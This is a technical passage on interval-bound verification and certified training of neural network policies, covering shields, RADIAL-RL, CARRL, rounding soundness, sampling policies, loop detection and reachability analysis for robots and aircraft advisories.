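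Merging matters because Particle World, one of the two tasks, produced about 60,000 unsafe sub-boxes on average, and searching them all would have used up much of the time saved. Including safe states in the merged regions only makes the shield run more often than necessary, so the guarantee still holds.

In Particle World, an agent moves across a plane to a target and must avoid collisions. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents and examined the five best. None collided in 100 trials, but the verifier found unsafe states for all five. At 95% confidence, 100 trials without a collision rule out only collision rates above 3%. In a further measurement, the five agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without the shield and no collisions with it.

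Running the shield at every step made the agents 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of their actions. With the verified regions, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and the agents were 13 to 22 times slower. Preparation took about two hours per agent on a computing cluster, nearly all of it for the Marabou checks.

In the second task, robot navigation, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou checks in this task to save time, so the shield was off in regions that ε-ProVe had only sampled, where a small share of the states could still break the rule.

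## Can a policy be trained so that its output intervals separate?

The remedies described so far work on a network with fixed weights. An engineer who also controls the training can change the weights until the intervals separate.

### Putting the bounds into the loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Gowal and colleagues, who worked on image classifiers, add a second loss for a box around each example. They take all images that differ from the example by at most ε in every pixel and propagate this box through the network. Then they assemble a set of worst-case scores, in which the correct label gets its lower bound and every other label its upper bound. The total loss is

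L = κ · ℓ(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct label. The second term is small only if the lower bound of the correct score is well above the other upper bounds, which is Moore's rule with room to spare.

In the example network at the state (0.8, 0.3), y1 leads y0 by 1.6, and the ordinary loss is about 0.18 if action 1 is correct. With ε = 0.1 the intervals are [0.2, 1.0] for y0 and [1.8, 2.6] for y1. The worst-case lead is 0.8 and the worst-case loss is 0.37.

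The radius formula shows which weights the second term changes. Let a be the weight of h1 in both outputs, currently 1. It cancels from the ordinary lead, so changing it does not affect the ordinary loss. But h1 has a radius of 0.2 here and adds 0.2·|a| to the radius of each output, so the worst-case lead is 1.2 − 0.4·|a|. Training on the worst case therefore shrinks a. It can also push a hidden neuron's whole interval below zero, where the ReLU turns it into a single point. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of training, reports that the resulting networks have sparser activations, which is consistent with this.

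At the start of training, the bounds are usually far too wide to be useful. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lower κ to ½ and raise ε to its target. In their tests, raising ε gradually was necessary for training. Their method differs from the earlier one by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev in this schedule, the loss and the merged last layer.

### The price in accuracy

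The table compares ordinary training with interval training. The verified error is the share of test images for which the verifier could not prove that the network gives the correct label everywhere in the box.

| Images and ε | Error, ordinary training | Error, interval training | Verified error, interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos), 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% | 67.96% |
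| ImageNet (reduced size), 1/255 | 48.84% | 84.04% | 93.87% |

On CIFAR-10, the error on undisturbed images tripled. A network often needs large weights to respond differently to similar inputs, but the worst-case loss penalizes large weights.

In return, the bounds became nearly exact. Interval propagation alone gave a verified error of 68.44% on CIFAR-10, while the much slower solver used for the table gave 67.96%. Interval training was also fast. For a small digit-recognition network, one pass over the data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a method with tighter bounds.

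### An overlap loss for policies

A policy's training data contain no correct labels. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use the action that the agent took instead. Their method, RADIAL-RL, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. For a Q-network, a state s and the action taken a, the penalty is the sum over all other actions y of

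D(y) · max(0, U(y) − L(a) + D(y)/2).

Here D(y) is the amount by which a's score exceeds y's at s itself, or zero if it does not. U(y) is the upper bound of y's score on a box of radius ε around s, and L(a) is the lower bound of a's score on the same box. The difference U(y) − L(a) is the overlap of the two intervals, and it is negative if there is a gap. A term is zero once the gap is at least D(y)/2. The factor D(y) keeps the penalty for overlap small when two actions are almost equally good, because confusing them loses little reward.

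At the state (0.8, 0.3) the lead is 1.6. With ε = 0.1 the gap between the intervals is 0.8, exactly half the lead, so the penalty is zero. With ε = 0.15 the intervals are [0, 1.2] and [1.6, 2.8]. The gap is then 0.4 and the penalty is 1.6 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.64, although Moore's rule already proves the ordering because 1.2 < 1.6.

The required gap of half the lead is an empirical choice, and the results depend on it. In the Atari game RoadRunner, the agent scored 44,495 with this setting and 20,385 when the required gap was a quarter of the lead. When it was three quarters, the agent scored 4,870, with or without an attack on its inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues think the policy had collapsed into a very simple one. This is a general risk because a policy that always takes the same action is easy to certify.

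The penalty also does nothing at states where the agent took the lowest-scoring action, because every D(y) is then zero. A symmetric version, meant to fix this, did better under strong attacks in one game and worse in another. The formula printed for its extra term subtracts the bounds in the wrong order, so it would penalise separated intervals.

The Q-network in RADIAL-RL has a "dueling" design, which computes each score as the value of the state plus an advantage for the action. Oikarinen and colleagues bound only the advantages. The example network can be written this way, with the state value h1 + 0.3 and the advantages −h2 − 0.3 and h2 + 0.3. On the whole unit square, the advantages lie in [−1.3, −0.3] and [0.3, 1.3], so Moore's rule proves the ordering that it could not prove from the full scores. The proof is valid because both scores contain the same state value at any one state.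 Bounding only the advantages also protects the value estimate during training. If the full scores were bounded, training could narrow their intervals by shrinking the weight of h1, which would leave the choice of action unchanged but lose the network's estimate of how good the state is.

### How many actions were certified?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-RL on four Atari games in which an attacker could change every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. They report the action certification rate, roughly the share of the agent's decisions for which the bounds prove that no such change would alter the action. SA-DQN, an earlier method, requires a fixed gap of 1 between scores.

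| Game | Ordinary agent: reward without → with attack | RADIAL agent: reward without → with attack | Certified, RADIAL | Certified, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 → 29.5 | 1,349.5 → 1,349.5 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Freeway | 33.9 → 0 | 33.2 → 33.35 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 89.4% | 100% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 → 0 | 44,495 → 44,445 | 99.4% | 60.2% |

None of the ordinary agents' decisions could be certified. RADIAL produced certified decisions with almost no loss of reward, unlike in image classification, where certifying labels reduced accuracy. However, ε was also small here.

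An agent with a high certification rate can still play badly. In Pong, SA-DQN had every decision certified at 1/255 but lost almost every point under an attack five times as strong, while the RADIAL agent still won them all. The rate also doesn't measure how much reward the agent would lose if its action changed. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which uses Moore's rule at every step to exclude actions that no attack of a given strength could cause. The agent then takes the worst remaining action. By this measure, an ordinary agent trained with a different algorithm, A3C, scored 0.5 in BankHeist, but it scored 1,102.5 under the actual attack. Either the attack was weak or the bounds were loose, and we can't determine which from these two scores.

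*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) applies the same exclusion during training. It trains a separate network to estimate the long-term reward if an attacker always causes the worst of the remaining actions, so training accounts for harm that builds up over many steps. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) computes interval bounds on action values for radio communication under jamming.

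### Choosing the action with the best lower bound

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) leaves the trained network as it is and changes how the policy picks an action. Its method, CARRL, assumes that noise or an attacker has shifted the sensor readings by at most ε. It computes a lower bound for each action's value over the box of possible true states and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

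Suppose action 0 scores 1.0 with the interval [0.1, 1.9], and action 1 scores 0.9 with the interval [0.7, 1.1]. A greedy policy takes action 0, but CARRL takes action 1 because its lower bound over the box is higher (0.7 versus 0.1).

CARRL needs no gap between the intervals, so it can choose an action even when Moore's rule returns "undecided". If its lower bounds were exact, it would also choose any action that is best at every state in the box. At the state where that action's value is lowest, every other action has a lower value, and therefore a lower minimum. Loose bounds can make CARRL miss that action. It computes its bounds with a linear relaxation instead of plain intervals.

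A follow-up paper, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a certificate that bounds how far the chosen action may fall short of the best one at the true state. In the example above, the shortfall is at most 1.9 − 0.7 = 1.2. The certificate applies only to the network's estimates, which may be wrong.

In a simulation of a robot among pedestrians, collisions became less frequent as ε grew, but the reward rose only until ε reached about 0.1. At larger values, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that the larger boxes contained states far from the training data, where the value estimates are poor. On the pole-balancing task, noise cut the reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180.

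### Why do looser bounds train better networks?

Tighter bounds prove more about a given network, but in the experiments in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), training with tighter bounds led to fewer certified examples. The paper proves that this would not happen with perfect optimisation. If one kind of bound is always tighter than another, the best weights for the tighter kind certify at least as many examples as the best weights for the looser kind. The table shows results for a digit classifier with ε = 0.3, where a higher tightness score means tighter bounds on an ordinarily trained network.

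| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals, with CROWN for the last layer | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Linear relaxation as in Neurify | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that some tight bounds, unlike plain interval bounds, jump as training adjusts the network. When a ReLU's incoming sum can have either sign, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, depending on which end of the sum's interval is farther from zero. Suppose the sum lies in [w − 1, w + 1] and the output is ReLU(sum) + 1, where w is a number that training adjusts. At w = 0 CROWN's lower bound is 1, but as soon as w is positive the slope switches and the bound drops to just above 0. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the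 loss, which doesn't reflect such a drop.

The second explanation is that tight bounds can depend on the weights in a very complicated way. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. But the upper line of a linear relaxation contains a division by u − l, which also depends on the weights. Over several layers, this produces ratios of polynomials of very high degree. Jovanović and colleagues derive an upper limit of 24,576 on the degree for two hidden layers and 64 neurons in every layer. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

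Every tighter method in the table has at least one of these two defects, and plain intervals have neither. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because attempts to repair one defect usually made something else worse, and no repaired version beat plain intervals. The advantage of plain intervals does not come from their looseness. When Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU, the certified share fell to 80.0%, and widening by 5 reduced it to 13.4%.

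The pattern has exceptions. Schemes that combine CROWN-based and interval losses often beat intervals alone, and Gowal and colleagues found that a tighter method did better on CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255. For policies, Oikarinen and colleagues compared plain intervals with the mixed bounds in the table's third row. Plain intervals did clearly better in RoadRunner (44,495 against 35,240), slightly worse in Freeway, and about the same in the other two games.

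### Results since 2024

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods for certified training still have interval bounds at their core. The formulation in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) bounds the differences between the correct score and the others, rather than each score separately. It is less clear how much the newer methods improve on older ones, because their claimed advantage shrank significantly when *CTBENCH* gave the older methods an equally good training schedule, verifier and tuning.

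Some research on certified policies has moved away from interval bounds. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses policy smoothing, which adds random noise to observations and derives a guarantee on expected total reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) finds that training an agent to avoid risk generally improves its certified lower bounds, though too much caution worsens them. Neither kind of guarantee ensures that a policy obeys a behavioural rule throughout a region.

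### A box around a state and the box of a rule

In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) distinguish local properties, which concern inputs near one sample, from global properties, which do not depend on any sample and give stronger guarantees. RADIAL-RL trains for local properties, whereas the rule about turning left when an obstacle is close on the right is global.

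RADIAL's Atari boxes have a radius of 1/255 in each input. In the box of the robot's rule, three of the four inputs range from 0.07 to 1, so their radius is 0.465, about 119 times RADIAL's. By the radius formula, a network would need far smaller weights on those inputs to keep its output intervals equally narrow. Covering the rule's box would take about 15 million boxes of RADIAL's size.

A local certificate also protects whatever action the policy already prefers. A robot that always turns right beside an obstacle on its right could have all its decisions certified. To train for the rule, the loss must name the permitted action, for example by penalising

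max(0, U(right) − L(left) + margin)

on sub-boxes of the rule's region. Existing tools can accommodate such a loss. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, describe a language for training objectives that combine ordinary losses, bound-based losses and arbitrary specifications. But the image and Atari experiments above used small boxes around individual examples, so their certification rates are weak evidence that training can separate the intervals across a whole rule. The penalty in the surgical study did refer to the rules themselves, but it acted only at states that the arm visited during training.

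## What does a proved ordering leave uncovered?

A proof that an ordering holds everywhere in a rule's box assumes exact arithmetic and a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action. The proof covers one decision at a time, and its value depends on how well the box and the required action were chosen. Any of these limitations can cause problems for a deployed robot.

### Rounding

Rounding errors can produce a false proof. Suppose the upper bound of y0 is the sum of three terms of 0.664, which is 1.992, and the lower bound of y1 is 1.99. The intervals overlap, so the rule should not prove that y1 is larger. But a machine that keeps two decimals rounds each term to 0.66, gets a sum of 1.98 and reports a proof. If both outputs reach these bounds at the same state, the policy takes action 0 there.

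Outward rounding, which Moore used, prevents this error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Each of the three terms becomes 0.67, so their sum is 2.01 and the verdict is "undecided".

Real machines keep more digits. Single-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0000001 apart, so rounding rarely matters when the gap between two intervals is 0.1. It matters when the gap is tiny, and splitting tends to produce tiny gaps because a verifier stops splitting a sub-box as soon as there is any gap. Large weights also magnify rounding errors. In the network with the narrow spike, storing the constant 0.501 in single precision can shift it by 0.00000003, and the weight of 4000 multiplies that error to about 0.0001.

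The policy also rounds, and may round differently from the verifier. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), so the same weights can give different scores on two machines that add in different orders. If the verifier uses the same order and precision as the policy, its outward-rounded bounds also contain the policy's rounded scores, but otherwise they may not.

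A more general remedy is to widen each neuron's interval by the largest rounding error the policy could make in computing that neuron's value. For a sum of n products whose absolute values total S, the single-precision error is at most about n · S · 2⁻²⁴ by standard error analysis, whatever the order of addition. With 50 products and S = 10, this is 0.00003. If the policy does all its arithmetic in 16-bit half precision, the factor is 2⁻¹¹ and the bound rises to about 0.24, which could easily exceed the gap. The policy's weights are then also rounded to half precision, so the verifier should load the rounded weights.

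It is unclear how often current verifiers go wrong for this reason. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), Tsao and Talbot tested four established tools and their own, JET, on nine tasks from a benchmark designed to expose incorrect verifiers. They switched off the "attacks", quick searches for counterexamples that many tools run before attempting a proof. On two tasks that have counterexamples, α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU both wrongly reported that the property held. On a GPU, α,β-CROWN made this mistake on one of the two tasks and left the other undecided.

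α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on the same benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used a different configuration with attacks. An attack that finds a counterexample ends the run before a faulty proof can begin, so good competition results can hide this kind of fault.

The experiment does not establish that rounding caused the wrong answers. PyRAT comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it rounds outwards on a CPU but not on a GPU, where the PyTorch library doesn't let it control the rounding direction. However, the version with outward rounding ran out of time on both tasks. JET rounds outwards on GPUs and made no errors, but it settled only these two tasks, both by finding a counterexample. It reported no proofs, so the test provides little evidence about whether its proofs are sound.

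Tsao and Talbot also found that Gurobi, an optimisation program of a kind some verifiers rely on, returned a solution outside the boxes computed by a solver with outward rounding. The problem involved sines and cosines, and the solution was outside the boxes by less than 10⁻¹³. An error that small could change a verdict only if the gap were extremely narrow. For the wider problem of deployed networks, they point to *No Soundness in the Real World*, a 2025 paper by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity.

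### Policies that sample their actions

If a policy samples its action from the softmax probabilities, a proved ordering shows only that one action is more probable than another.

In the example network, y1 exceeds y0 by exactly 0.6 wherever x1 ≤ x2. With two actions, the softmax probability of action 0 is

p_0 = 1 / (1 + exp(y1 − y0)),

which is 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. The ordering holds at every state in the box, yet over half of the box a sampling policy takes action 0 about one time in three.

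A bound on the difference still helps, because it limits this probability. If y_j − y_a is at least m_j for each rival j, then

p_a ≤ 1 / (1 + sum of exp(m_j) over all rivals j).

With two actions, a lead of 6.9 limits the probability of the forbidden action to about one in a thousand per decision, and a lead of 13.8 limits it to about one in a million. With a lead of 13.8, the chance of taking the action at least once in 1,000 decisions is at most about 0.1%. For a sampling policy, the verifier should therefore report the bound on the lead, not just whether it is positive.

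An engineer can also divide all the scores by a small number before the softmax. Dividing by 0.1 leaves the ordering unchanged but turns a lead of 0.6 into a lead of 6, which cuts the 35% probability to 0.25%. The simplest remedy is to stop sampling after training and always take the most probable action.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used three training algorithms, two of which produce policies that sample their actions. They then treated these policies as deterministic. They note that for the original sampling policies, their method can detect that a violation is possible but can't determine how likely it is.

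Removing the randomness can trap a robot in a loop, because a deterministic robot that returns to an earlier state repeats the same actions forever. If a robot that samples its actions takes each step of such a loop with a probability of 90%, it has only a 12% chance of still being in the loop after 20 steps.

### Loops

A robot that turns right in one state and left in the next, without moving forward in between, is back where it started, even though each action may have been acceptable on its own. A comparison of scores at a single state cannot express this fault, because the fault lies in the combination of the two decisions.

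Amir and colleagues looked for such loops in policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. Each policy receives seven laser distance readings, taken 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of the target. The robot can drive 5 centimetres forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. Because the turning angle equals the angle between the beams, readings of l1 to l7 before a right turn become l2 to l8 afterwards, and only l8 is new.

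A verifier can therefore check two decisions at once by placing two copies of the network side by side. The first copy reads l1 to l7. The second reads l2 to l8, with the same target distance and the target direction shifted by one twelfth of a circle. The combined network's ten inputs are eight readings, one direction and one distance. If the first copy picks "right" and the second picks "left" for some input, the robot is in an endless loop.

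Interval propagation could handle this combined network too. A sub-box is free of the loop if some output is always larger than "right" in the first copy, or if some output is always larger than "left" in the second. Amir and colleagues used the complete verifier Marabou instead. They also used twelve copies of the network to search for full circles, in which the robot makes the same turn twelve times in a row.

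They trained 780 policies, each of which reached the target in at least 96% of training attempts. Of these, 619 could enter the two-step loop. Among the searches for full circles that finished, 45% found one for DDQN, which is value-based, compared with 31% for Reinforce and 12% for PPO, which both produce probabilities. When three rules about collisions were also checked, only two policies had no detected violation. Searches usually took seconds for one decision, minutes for two and hours for twelve, and some of the longest hit the 12-hour limit.

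The two remaining policies are not proved safe. To compare algorithms whose scores have different scales, the study counted a violation only if the forbidden action won by a minimum margin. For the collision rules, the required margin was larger than the actual winning margin in about 75% of sampled decisions. A policy could therefore drive towards an obstacle with a typical winning margin and still pass. The 778 violations are real, but the margin makes the count of unsafe policies a lower bound.

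A proof also applies only to the weights that the verifier examined, so an engineer who trains a verified policy further has to verify it again. Each algorithm had 52 training runs, and each run supplied policies from five stages of training. Sometimes a policy satisfied one of the two full-circle properties but a later policy from the same run no longer did. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO.

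### From one decision to a whole trajectory

The loop searches need no model of the robot's surroundings because a robot that turns on the spot sees the same obstacles again. To show that a moving robot never hits anything, a verifier needs a model of how each action changes the state. Interval reachability combines such a model with bounds on the network:

1. Start with a box that contains all possible initial states.
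2. Bound the network's outputs on this box to find the actions it may take.
3. Put the bounds on the state and the action into the model, and compute a box that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that this box does not touch the unsafe states, then repeat from step 2.

Each new box usually contains some states that the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from the whole box, so the error can accumulate. For example, suppose the next state is x + u and the controller sets u = −0.5x. Then x halves at every step, so from [−1, 1] it shrinks to within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. If the verifier adds separate intervals for x and u, the first step gives [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]. This interval grows by half at every step and reaches [−57.7, 57.7] after ten steps.

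This is the dependency problem again, now between the controller and the system it controls. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, show how much it can hide. Their example has two state variables, and the second changes at the rate

x1 − 2·x2 + u, with u = −3·x1 − 3·x2.

The system returns to zero even without the controller, and the controller speeds this up. The task is to find which boxes |x1| ≤ a, |x2| ≤ b a verifier can prove the state never leaves.

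Separate intervals don't prove the claim for any ratio a/b. At the point (0, b), the controller sets u = −3b, which decreases x2, but its output interval for the whole box also contains +3b, which would increase x2. Computing the controller's interval separately for each edge of the box proves the claim when a/b is between 0.5 and 1.25. Substituting the formula for u first turns the rate into −2·x1 − 5·x2 and raises the upper limit to 2.5. As with the difference of two outputs, this helps because terms cancel before the intervals are computed.

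For a neural network, the substitution uses linear bounds instead of an exact formula. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) combines it with splitting. At every time step, the algorithm encloses the current states in one box, cuts it into parts, and bounds the network on each part with CROWN. It then cuts the parts again for the calculation with the model, where it can reuse the network bounds.

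For a policy with a few fixed actions, a proved ordering removes the controller's contribution to the error. When the policy selects the same action everywhere in the current box, u is a single known number with no width. If two actions remain possible, the verifier has to follow both, and k such steps can produce 2^k branches.

### What current tools can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 control problems. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

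One of the problems, VerticalCAS, uses an output ordering directly. Each second, it gives a pilot whichever of nine pieces of advice, such as "do not climb", has the highest score. At each step, the tool CROWN-Reach bounds the scores and checks that only one piece of advice is possible. This is the "always choose action j" property, with j found during the analysis.

Problems with many steps are the hardest. In CartPole, the controller makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. Only the tool CORA proved the pole-balancing property, and only after the range of each of the four initial state variables was cut to 40% of its original size, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. For a docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states that CORA computed "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety limit, but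 the exploding set suggests that accumulated error also contributes.

Training can make these proofs much easier. In a robot-navigation problem, the tools checked two networks of the same size. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single states, much like the interval training described above.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
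|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds, 640 sub-boxes | 22 seconds, 25 sub-boxes |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 seconds |

There is only one network of each kind, so the size of the benefit may differ for other networks, but its direction is the same with all three tools.

A proof of this kind covers only the model of the system, and the real system may behave differently. Three tools proved that a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds keeps a pendulum in its safe range. A fourth, immrax, modelled the same controller as acting continuously and found that it fails. In VerticalCAS, the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only one fixed strategy for choosing it at a time. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the property holds if the pilot always picks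 the middle acceleration and fails if the pilot always picks the one that brings the two aircraft closest together.

### When the property is wrong

A verifier checks the property it receives, and that property may not match what the engineer wants.

A box can include states that never occur. The 619 policies with a two-step loop had all done well in training, so many of the looping states may be rare or unreachable. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical robot that policies with detected faults misbehaved, but their searches do not measure how often a robot would enter the states that trigger those faults. Interval reachability can help by replacing a box of all conceivable states with one computed from the initial states.

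A box can also omit dangerous states, which is worse because a proof then gives false confidence. The Turtlebot's rule for obstacles straight ahead forbids driving forward when the middle beam reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres and all other beams read at least 0.2. The second condition is meant to ensure that the robot has room to turn. However, it excludes a flat wall 0.15 metres ahead, because the neighbouring beams, 30 degrees to either side, read 0.15/cos(30°), or about 0.17 metres. The rules for obstacles on the front left and front right don't cover this state either, because they require the middle beam to read at least 0.2. A policy could therefore satisfy all three collision rules and still drive into the wall. A further box would cover this case.

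Some hazards don't appear in the network's inputs. At a distance of 20 centimetres, neighbouring beams are about 10 centimetres apart, so a table leg can stand between them without changing any reading. The network then receives the same inputs as it would if the path were clear, so no property of the network can distinguish the two cases. Addressing this hazard requires a better sensor or a slower robot.

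The required behaviour can also be impossible. In VerticalCAS the other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds. If the other aircraft starts 129 feet below and the own aircraft is descending at 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest upward acceleration in the model, 10.7 feet per second squared, leaves a distance of 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 after two. No advice can prevent the violation, and the same is true at 28.5 feet per second. The tools correctly report that the property fails for these two of the four starting speeds, but these failures are not evidence of a flaw in the network.

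The violation is also not yet a near collision. The benchmark's definition also requires the aircraft to be close horizontally, and after ten seconds they are still 15 seconds away from being that close. Before blaming a policy for a counterexample, an engineer should therefore check whether any available action would have met the requirement and whether violating it does any harm.

A robot that only turns on the spot obeys all three collision rules but is useless. Amir and colleagues therefore measured how much free space a policy needs ahead before it will drive forward. Of the two policies that passed all six checks, one can move forward with an obstacle about 0.42 metres ahead, while the other never moves forward with an obstacle closer than 0.88 metres.
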